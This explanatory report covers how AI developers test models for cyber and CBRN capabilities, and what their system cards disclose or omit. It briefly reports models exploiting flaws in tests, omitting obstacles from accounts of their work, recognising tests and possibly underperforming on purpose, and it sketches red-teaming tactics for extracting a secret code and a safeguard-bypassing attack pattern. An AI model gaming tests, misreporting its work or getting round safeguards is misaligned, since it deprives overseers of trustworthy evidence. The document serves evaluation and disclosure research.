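# What AI Developers Publish and Withhold About Their Tests for Harm and Dangerous Capabilities

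## How do developers test for harm, and what could they publish about it?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test them before release for abilities that could help someone do great harm. These tests are usually called dangerous capability evaluations, and most concern cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. When the model is released, the developer normally publishes some account of the testing and keeps the rest private.

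Companies and governments rely partly on test results when making decisions about releasing a model, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that more than 100 experts helped to produce. In 2025 several developers put extra safeguards on new models because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological weapon. To judge a decision like that, an outsider has to know what kind of test it was based on.

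### The kinds of test

The cheapest kind of test is a question benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, compares it to a student's exam. A harmless question might describe a sourdough starter that has stopped rising and offer five possible causes. Software can usually mark the answers, so a developer can finish a round of benchmarks in days. As with an exam, a high mark for knowledge is weak evidence of what anyone could do with that knowledge in a laboratory.

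An uplift study tests how much a model helps people by having some do a task with it and others do the task without it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 people with little laboratory experience into a real lab for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models alongside the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The tasks began with handling a pipette and went on to steps that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI (5.2%) finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%).

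That looks like no uplift, but with nine finishers in total the study could easily have missed a modest effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models date from mid-2025, so the result is a poor guide to those on sale at the end of 2026. Other uplift studies don't need a lab. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered biology questions over two months, while 47 people with a science background and some programming experience worked on longer computer tasks, typically one each.

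Red-teaming is less orderly than asking a fixed list of questions. People or programs deliberately try to make the system produce harmful output or fail, and they change their approach according to what they see. For example, a shop's chatbot might have instructions to keep a discount code secret. A red-teamer could ask for the code directly, ask again while posing as the manager, ask in Welsh, and then ask for one letter at a time. This flexibility turns up problems that a fixed list would miss, but it also makes the results hard to reproduce. Bengio and colleagues note that results vary with the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the tools available. Even when a team finds no problems, the system may still have some.

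To test for cyberattack capabilities, testers can have the model attack practice machines. In a capture-the-flag task, it has to break into one system and retrieve a hidden "flag", such as a code word in a file. A cyber range is a whole simulated network, where an attack takes many steps in the right order. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, built a 32-step range called The Last Ones, which it estimated would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. That network had no active defenders. By December the institute had a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026)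 reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

A safeguard test checks the protections around a model: its training to refuse, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and the monitoring of users. For example, a developer could forbid a model to give out cake recipes and then count how many of a hundred disguised requests for one succeed. Red-teamers often do this work, so safeguard testing overlaps with red-teaming. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that AISI's red-teamers found a single attack pattern that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied.

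### Elicitation, with safeguards and without

A model's score depends heavily on how hard the testers try to get it to perform well. Elicitation covers everything they use to do this: the prompts, the tools, any extra training (fine-tuning) and the computing budget. Testers measure much of that budget in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much a model's token budget affects its test scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, raising the budget from the usual 64,000 tokens to 5 million increased scores by about 12 percentage points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark that testers already run with large budgets, nearly doubling the budget added 0.3 points. On a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were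 still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. A score from a test like this last one is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability, and nobody has measured how much higher that ability is.

Test results also depend on the harness, the software that gives the model its tools, keeps track of earlier steps and lets it retry after a mistake. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber tasks when the harness summarized earlier work instead of letting the model lose access to it.

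Putting more effort into a test does not always make it more informative. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from an industry body whose members include the large developers, recommends matching the effort to what a realistic attacker could manage, which takes judgement. Scores can also be too high. METR, an independent evaluator, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a human about 13 hours. After its reviewers excluded successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

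Tests also differ in whether the model's safeguards are on. Pre-mitigation results come from a model without its safeguards, often a version that the developer has trained to refuse very little. Post-mitigation results come from the model with its safeguards in place. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, developers use pre-mitigation results to find the upper limit of what the model can do, and so which protections it needs, and post-mitigation results to see how much risk is left.

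Confusing tests of a model without safeguards with tests of the protected model leads to mistakes. AISI switched off the cyber safeguards for Zero Energy, so anyone who reads its results as a description of the public product will overestimate what an ordinary customer can get from it. A developer that tests only the protected model may record many refusals but learn little about what someone could get from a stolen copy or by using a working jailbreak (a way around the safeguards).

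### From a score to a decision

Developers set capability thresholds in advance to define which test results call for action. One such threshold is the ability to give significant help to a person with basic technical training who wants to make a CBRN weapon. Developers publish the thresholds, and what they will do on reaching them, in a policy called a safety framework. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Developers typically promise to add stronger security, restrict access or hold a model back if it crosses a threshold. In the version of OpenAI's framework that Bengio and colleagues describe, a "High" capability requires safeguards and security controls, and a "Critical" one requires OpenAI to halt further development until those controls meet a stricter standard.

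Connecting the threshold to a test is hard because nobody can run the real event, so developers look for a stand-in. A common one is the performance of human experts. If a novice with the model still does much worse than a virologist on the key technical tasks, the developer takes that as evidence that lack of skill remains an obstacle. The developer is assuming that danger begins somewhere near expert level, which is plausible, but outsiders might want to check that judgement. Designated decision-makers, ideally not the people who ran the tests, then weigh the evidence and decide whether to release the model.

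When developers release a model, they describe the tests and their results in a model report, also called a system card or model card. The level of detail varies widely between companies.

### What one number leaves open

Suppose a developer reports only that its model scored 83% on 100 questions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's federal industry department (ISED), uses the same figures. The score is an estimate, because the 100 questions are only a sample of the similar questions the testers might have written, and a different hundred would probably have given a different score. The 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such samples, runs from about 74% to 89%.

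The limits of about 74% and 89% come from the Wilson method, a standard one for percentages. With p = 0.83, n = 100 and z = 1.96, the centre of the range is (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n) ≈ 0.818. The distance from the centre to either end is z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n) ≈ 0.073. A rival model with 87% might be no better, because 87% falls within this range.

The interval allows for luck in the choice of questions and for nothing else. A reader would still need to know:

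- Whether the safeguards were on. If they were, some of the 17 misses may be refusals, and the model may have known those answers perfectly well.
- How people do on the same questions. A score of 83% is alarming if specialists average 40%, and much less so if a student with a search engine gets 90%.
- How many attempts the model had. If the testers gave credit when any of five tries was right, a model with only a 30% chance on each independent try would score 83%, because 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83.
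- What score would have caused concern. If the line was 95%, the model is clearly below it. If the line was 80%, the model is above it, but the interval extends to both sides and the test has not settled the matter.

Even with all four answers, the reader would not know what the test questions covered or why doing well on them would bring anyone closer to a weapon.

### The pieces of information and who might see them

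An assessment produces at least seven separate pieces of information, and a developer can publish some of them and withhold others. Help Net Security's news report *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) covers Zero Energy in enough detail to illustrate them.

| Piece | What it contains | In the Zero Energy test |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Who might do harm, how, and where a model could help | An intruder who can reach a company's network but has no login for it |
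| Method | How the testers set up, ran and scored the test | Success means recovering the administrator's password hash for the research systems |
| Test items | The questions, tasks or environments themselves | The simulated network and its configuration |
| Elicitation details | Prompts, tools, budget, state of the safeguards | Safeguards off; a median of 73.1 million tokens per run for GPT-6.2 Astra |
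| Raw results | Every answer, log and score | The record of each run, solved or not |
| Interpretation | What the testers conclude, and how firmly | A significant step up, but no proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation |
| Release decision | What the developer did about it, and why | A matter for OpenAI, not for AISI |

A detail from one row can change how a reader should interpret another. In Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let the model reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, which made the start easier than AISI had intended. A reader could not learn this from the success rate. Evaluators can also publish some of this information while withholding the rest. ISED suggests that evaluators who cannot safely release a set of weapons questions should still explain how they created and validated it, perhaps with a few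 invented examples.

A developer has to decide which pieces should reach each of four audiences: the public, vetted experts, other developers and governments. The public includes customers, journalists and independent researchers, but also people who mean harm, and a developer cannot publish to some of them without reaching the rest. Vetted experts, such as a virologist or a security researcher under a confidentiality agreement, can check the technical substance. Other developers face the same threats and could reuse a good test, but they are also competitors. Governments can combine a company's findings with their own intelligence, and some can compel a company to act. ISED divides the audiences slightly differently, grouping governments with oversight bodies as "trusted actors" and treating the tested system's own developer as a separate audience.

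People who want to withhold information about a test tend to cite one of three problems, and their argument is stronger in some cases than in others.

An information hazard is a risk created by the spread of true information, in this case information that helps someone cause harm. For example, publishing a set of test questions would create an information hazard if the answer key explained how to make a weapon.

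An attention hazard is the risk that a publication will alert harmful actors to a possibility they had not noticed. The publication need not contain instructions, since learning that experts are worried about a particular method may be enough.

Contamination means that test questions or answers have reached a model's training data or search results. The model can then get full marks without having become more capable, so its score no longer measures ability.

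## What do developers disclose today, and what do they leave out?

The most detailed measurements of what developers disclose date from 2025 and cover models that developers have since replaced. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a checklist of the details a reader needs to judge a question-based benchmark in chemistry or biology.

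STREAM has 28 items under six headings: which threat the test relates to, how testers wrote and marked it, how they elicited the model's best work, how the model scored, how people or other systems scored, and what the developer concluded. Some items are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic marking, so no more than 23 apply to any one test. For most tests, two of the three researchers independently rated each item as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. All three then settled the disagreements and sent their ratings to the companies for comment. A developer that withheld a detail for a stated security reason could still earn credit if a third party attested to it.

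None of the reports came close to meeting every item. Google DeepMind's best-documented test met 5 of 19 items, at least in part, and Anthropic's met 11 of 23. OpenAI met 11 of 20 on ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, but only 8 of 22 on a set of long-form questions about biological risk. A report combining the best treatment of each item from all three would have met 16 of 23, eight of them in full, so each company could have improved a good deal by copying the other two. On virology, for example, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but not the scores of human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores but no confidence intervals.

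All three reports omitted the same seven items, including an example question, a full account of the elicitation, and a statement of what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. A developer might worry that an example question would help an attacker or leak into training data. Stating what result would have changed its conclusion seems less risky, because a developer can give that score without revealing any questions.

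### Three gaps that changed the picture

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six tests with those of earlier Gemini models, and the new model did somewhat better. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts to the same chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. Readers most needed this comparison because developers often treat expert level as the danger point. The virology comparison is rough because the experts took a harder version of the test than the model did.

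OpenAI's virology result depended on the question format. The Virology Capabilities Test, written by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, consists of questions about how to fix problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio recommends a version in which the model must pick every correct answer, and when it ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's report therefore showed no progress in virology between the two models, probably because the easier format no longer distinguished them.

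OpenAI was open about which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. The set of questions also changed slightly between the two versions. But OpenAI did not explain in the report how the format might affect the score. It did clearly explain its change to ProtocolQA, which it converted from a multiple-choice test to one with open-ended answers.

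Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions as covering biological weapons and specific steps in making them. Readers can't tell from that description whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project, and the two would justify very different levels of concern. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example with the dangerous parts removed, which would take only one question out of the private set. A score of 50% on 33 questions would also be uncertain by about 16 percentage points either way.

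These three reports were among the most detailed of their time. The researchers excluded companies that had published no report on their main model, or too little to compare, so typical practice in 2025 was worse than these marks suggest. In fairness to the companies, they wrote their reports before STREAM existed, and McCaslin was also STREAM's lead author. The comparison leaves out uplift studies and red-teaming, which STREAM does not cover.

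A long report can still score poorly on the STREAM checklist. In *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, credited Anthropic with a high level of detail on Claude Opus 4, including ten or more chemical and biological evaluations over 16 pages. Yet Anthropic met fewer than half of the STREAM items on every benchmark.

### Safeguards on, off or unstated

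Under STREAM, developers should report which safeguards were active during a test. A review from March 2025 found that many developers reported this badly or not at all. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that readers need results from the model both with and without its safeguards, because the combination determines what kind of release is safe. If a model has dangerous abilities but reliably refuses to use them, a company may be able to offer it through its own servers, but should not publish its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because anyone who downloads them can train the refusals away. If a model has no dangerous abilities but answers every harmful request, it does little damage, but the developer needs better safeguards before it builds a more capable one.

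Among the developers they reviewed, only OpenAI, in its report on o1, gave detailed results for both conditions. The others fell short in different ways:

- Google tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with its safeguards on. It also let customers fine-tune the model on any data they liked, which made the safeguards easy to remove, so the missing result was the more important one.
- Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude 3 and 3.5 for CBRN risks, but did not define how often that version refused. It published no matching results for the protected model.
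- Meta summed up its CBRN testing of Llama 3.1 in one sentence, which reported no meaningful help to malicious users. The sentence does not reveal which version Meta tested. In a separate cyber study, models that Meta described as lacking guardrails still refused some requests.
- DeepSeek and Alibaba gave no details of either kind of test. Alibaba did publish a brief check of how often Qwen-2 went along with requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy.

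Bowen and colleagues found that government institutes and independent evaluators also mostly tested the protected models, possibly because companies gave them access to no others.

### Scores without an argument

Even a full set of results needs explanation. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), Stein-Perlman reviewed the same three companies' reports and complained that the companies rarely explained why their results indicated safety.

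OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Its o3 model scored near the top of the scale on one of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that o3 was still below its "High" threshold, but did not explain how the scores supported that conclusion. It also argued that its models did not do well enough on professional-level capture-the-flag cybersecurity tasks to be dangerous. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of these tasks, and OpenAI had not stated what level of performance would be dangerous.

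Stein-Perlman had similar complaints about Anthropic. The company judged that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for biological weapons, but mostly did not explain what its test thresholds meant or which tests it based that decision on. For three cyber ranges, it reported only that Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of them. Google DeepMind mentioned open-ended biological red-teaming but published only its six multiple-choice results. Stein-Perlman was less critical of Google DeepMind's cyber results, which he thought were low enough to suggest that the models were safe, though the company had not given its thresholds for those either.

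He also argued that the companies underestimated their models through weak elicitation, and that outsiders couldn't tell by how much. In one of his examples, researchers at another developer raised the success rate on a group of Meta's cyber tests from 5% to 100% through better elicitation. In another, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then got about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow several attempts. On part of a similar test, Anthropic got 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7, while METR had got 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but did not explain the difference.

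Stein-Perlman admits that he picked these examples because they were bad. They also don't show that any of the models was dangerous. He accepts that Meta's model had no dangerous cyber capabilities, but argues that Meta's tests could not have established this. That seems right, and it is the best reason for wanting developers to publish their reasoning as well as their scores. A company can reach a correct conclusion by a method that will fail on its next model, and a reader who sees only the conclusion will not notice. Stein-Perlman is less sure that better reporting would change companies' behavior, since he does not expect test results to affect their decisions much.

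### OpenAI's reports in autumn 2026

In 2025, the main claim in these reports was that the model could not do serious harm. OpenAI no longer makes that claim about cyberattacks for its newest models. In September 2026, it announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Once a developer concedes that its model can do this, its case for release depends on the safeguards, so readers need to see the tests of those safeguards as well as the capability scores.

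OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, covers the two models that followed, GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter Sol. OpenAI now groups its tests by the decision they are used for, with one group each for the High biological, Critical biological and Critical cyber thresholds, and separate sections for tests that are only informative. This answers part of Stein-Perlman's complaint, because readers can see which tests OpenAI based its decisions on. The card also has sections on threat models.

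The cyber results include enough context to be useful. One internal test used flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine that had become public between June and August 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026), Astra ran code of its choice on the target in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 50.5% for Sol and 31.5% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In a test by the security firm Irregular, Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used software. One flaw let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system. None of the models broke into a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges.

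OpenAI has not named that operating system, because the makers of the affected software are still dealing with the flaws. This omission is easier to defend than most of those from 2025, because readers still learn what the model achieved and where it failed, and OpenAI withholds only the detail that would help an attacker now.

OpenAI also reported unfavorable results. In early tests, both models resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI then changed which high-risk requests they refuse. When describing their own work, both models were also more likely to leave out obstacles they had met.

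The biological section includes tests that outsiders cannot repeat. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of Bio-Probe, in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI built the test from 21 unpublished results obtained from seven academics. Because the results are unpublished, the model is unlikely to have memorised them, but outsiders cannot check the scoring. The sample is also small. In a second new test, EUREKA-Bench, the model has to invent methods in computational biology. OpenAI says this is relevant to safety because scientific creativity could open dangerous lines of research that are hard to foresee. The o3-era reports rarely included this much explanation of how a test related to a threat.

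OpenAI's virology testing has changed too. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life-science research, lists the open-ended ProtocolQA and a virology test with several correct answers per question. It does not list the single-answer format that had made o1 and o3 look equal.

The best source for GPT-6.2's results with and without safeguards is an outside one, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It covers a version with no biological safeguards, a version with only the separate biological filters switched off, and versions with all safeguards on. With only the filters off, an early version of Astra rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The fully protected versions had refused throughout, so testing only the finished product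 would have missed the problem.

The reasoning behind the biological threshold remains harder to check. OpenAI placed both models at High and below Critical. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that scores fell slightly on the tests for High and rose slightly on those for Critical. He doubts that the models belong at Critical but isn't certain. One of his worries is that a model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly.

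### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is available to approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research. Readers therefore have to distinguish between the public product, the product for approved users, and the model with its safeguards off.

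Anthropic divides chemical and biological danger into two levels, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. It treats its strongest models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In June 2026, Anthropic conceded that this judgement was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and that Mythos 5 without safeguards could greatly help a well-resourced attacker. This frank admission makes the exact position of the CB-2 threshold more important.

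Anthropic published a good deal about how expert teams performed with Mythos 5.2, and thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the main results. In a scenario involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of the 16 participants thought they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without the model. In another involving rare earths, 14 of 16 thought so. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. No team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also described the model's failings, such as citing research of only shallow relevance and overrating the novelty of small changes to existing work.

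Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that this does not amount to CB-2, but asks what higher number would have. Would a feasibility score of 5 have been enough, or an estimate of 30 working days? Without an answer, each new model can be slightly better than the last and still fall below a threshold that nobody outside the company knows. Reed and colleagues found the same information missing from all three reports in 2025.

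Mowshowitz has the same complaint about the cyber results. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's second cyber tier, which requires a model to run operations entirely by itself, develop new means of attack and adapt as it goes. The model solved 341 of the 869 problems (39%) in a test called ExploitGym, though its share of the solvable problems is higher because some have no solution. It scored so well on another test, ExploitBench, that there is little room left to measure improvement. Anthropic had used both tests in September to compare Mythos 5.1 with earlier models. Repeating tests lets outsiders follow the trend until scores reach the maximum.

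The two companies' ratings are hard to compare. OpenAI rates its model at the highest level of cyber danger in its framework, while Anthropic rates a comparable model below the second tier of its own. The ratings may differ because the models do, or only because the companies set different thresholds.

Some of the figures Anthropic discloses are harder to interpret than others. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. That result includes both the number of flaws tested and a model for comparison. Anthropic also reported an unnamed security firm's finding that one in six of the bugs Mythos found had been missed by every other leading model the firm tried. Without the firm's name, readers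 cannot ask it how many bugs there were. The company also recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. The filters may now block fewer harmless requests, or they may let more harmful ones through, so the drop cannot confirm Anthropic's claim that the safeguards are as robust as before.

Both companies now also report how often their models show signs of recognising a test, which STREAM's list did not include. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 mentioned possibly being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. A low score is weaker evidence of safety if the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the test.

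### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind puts what it describes as the full results in a safety report and a summary in the model card, so someone who reads only the card will miss much of the evidence. Its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, explains its approach to cyber risk. Staff studied several high-impact attacks, worked with specialists to estimate what each step had cost the attackers, and asked how far AI could reduce those costs. This explanation shows readers why a cyber score might matter, which many reports earlier that year explained poorly.

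Google also reports a warning level below its main threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Google disclosed that the model had reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical one. Reporting both levels gives a better idea of how close a model is to the critical threshold than "not reached" alone would. Both Gemini models are older than the Anthropic and OpenAI models described above, so they are a poor guide to which company discloses the most today.

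xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, covers the same main areas. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, it undertakes to describe its methods and results for CBRN, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. Meta, by contrast, announced in 2025 that it had tested Llama 4 for biological and cyber risks and, as Stein-Perlman noted, published none of the results.

### Chinese developers

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that SemiAnalysis found a published safety result it could match to the specific model for 31 releases (3.6%). Nine releases (1.1%) had such a result by launch day. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 releases,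 which leaves 13 with some disclosure but no result that met its standard.

Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that a single figure or substantive finding was enough to meet that standard, and it could concern privacy or refusals as well as dangerous capabilities. But SemiAnalysis did not extend a result for a main model to its other sizes and versions, so a developer that released ten sizes of one model and tested only the largest would score one out of ten. This lowers the percentage and is one reason SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank companies by safety.

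The firm also stressed that a missing result does not prove that no test was run. DeepSeek, for instance, says it carries out safety evaluations and adversarial testing, but the firm did not count general statements like that. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that a Chinese research institute tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in 2025 and rated nine of them as medium risk. The institute also anonymised most of the results it reported, so readers usually can't connect a finding with a product.

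SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so the 3.6% does not show how far behind the Chinese companies are. American companies also release small and specialised models, and nobody has counted those by the same rules. Better evidence of a gap comes from a separate finding that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with public tests covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

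The table lists the main omissions that reviewers identified or that the published accounts make plain.

| Developer | Release | What the developer left out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3, April 2025 | Confidence intervals for virology; the effect of the easier question format; the biology score that would have crossed the High threshold |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | The private experiments behind Bio-Probe; the names of products with unfixed flaws |
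| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, May 2025 | An example from the 33 weapons questions; scores on the three cyber ranges; which tests decided the biological judgement |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | The results that would have triggered CB-2 or the second cyber tier; the name of the security firm it cited |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | Human expert scores; findings from biological red-teaming; cyber thresholds |
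| Meta | Llama 4, 2025 | All results of its biological and cyber tests |
| Nine Chinese developers | 857 releases, 2021 to September 2026 | A safety result specific to the model, for 826 releases |

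## When could publishing a test method help an attacker?

Developers often justify omissions like these by saying that a published detail might help someone make a weapon or get past a safeguard. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, sorts details by who can safely see them. It warns that a report describing how someone might misuse AI in biology could increase the risk the developer was trying to measure.

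The worry is a serious one, but it applies to some details much more than others. To justify keeping a particular detail secret, all four of these statements have to be true of it:

1. Harmful actors do not already have the information and would not get it some other way.
2. At least some of them would find it and understand it.
3. It would remove a real obstacle to causing harm.
4. The extra harm would outweigh what defenders gain from publication.

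If one of them is false, the misuse argument fails for that detail. The developer may still have another reason to withhold it, such as contamination.

### Who would learn something useful

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to judge whether a publication helps attackers more than defenders. They begin with what attackers would know anyway. A well-funded state programme may have discovered the information already, and a person with no training may be unable to use it. Publication makes the most difference to people between these extremes, in what they call the "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the information but could not have discovered it. This zone shifts depending on what researchers publish, because a difficult scientific insight mostly helps skilled groups, while ready-made code helps people who could never have written it.

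Many less capable people may not know a fact that some government surely knows already, so the government's knowledge is a weak defence of publishing it. Since 2020, AI has probably increased the number of people who could use such a fact once it is published, because a good model can explain a technical paper to someone who could not otherwise have followed it.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument, sometimes made by researchers, that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. Everyone in a field could make this argument at the same time. Shevlane and Dafoe would rather each researcher ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

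The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which gives the usual definition of the term, separates specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, from general ideas, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. A capable group may need only the idea, because it can work out the details itself. Even public facts can be hazardous if publishing draws attention to them, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. There are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary has to search for an effective one, and experts who discuss their worst fears shorten that search.

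Public concern about a weapon has drawn an attacker to it at least once, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018). Al-Qaeda started a biological weapons programme because American officials had shown how much they feared bioterrorism. Developers now name biological weapons in their public safety frameworks, and governments have warned about them for decades, so one more report that a company tested for biological risk doesn't draw attention to anything new. But a report might do so if it singled out a neglected pathogen or technique.

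Secrecy can also attract attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues think that attempts to suppress information late in the process are especially likely to backfire, because a public argument over whether to release the information draws attention to its danger. A developer would do better to decide what to leave out before writing the report.

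Drawing attention to a threat isn't enough to enable someone to build a weapon. Lewis and colleagues compare a harmful project to a puzzle, in which a new piece is less dangerous when many others are still missing. The most dangerous piece to publish is the one that is hardest to find. That piece may be a practical skill that scientists seldom write down, which a page of facts won't supply. The danger also depends on the reader, since a rogue state with laboratories might be able to use a finding that would be worthless to a terrorist without them.

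### Why biology and software differ

Defenders read publications too, and how much they can do with them varies greatly between fields. When someone reports a software flaw, the company responsible can often write a fix, or patch, within weeks and send it to users automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret protects people less than it might seem to. For both reasons, security researchers usually warn the company privately and publish later, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

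Jeff Kaufman moved from software engineering to biosecurity and found that the habits he had learned no longer made sense. In *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture* (jefftk, 2023), he credits openness with making computers much safer, but thinks it would be dangerous in biology. The human body can't be patched like software. A defence against one pathogen can take years to develop, a general defence may be impossible, and protecting people in the meantime could be hugely expensive. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, which still had no vaccine when they wrote.

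The difference is between weaknesses that people can fix quickly and those they cannot, and some of the slow ones have nothing to do with biology. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete fix was for each building to stop using a master-key system. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, although publishing such weaknesses was normal practice in his own field.

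Secrecy is not always the better choice when a remedy would take a long time to develop, because publication can prompt people to start work on it. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported that they had modified mousepox, a relative of smallpox, and that the new virus killed vaccinated mice. Critics feared that someone would try the same with smallpox. Other experts thought the paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine might not be enough, which prompted work on drugs. Lewis and colleagues do not settle the dispute, but they think publishing needed an unusually strong justification because the worst outcome was a catastrophe for civilization.

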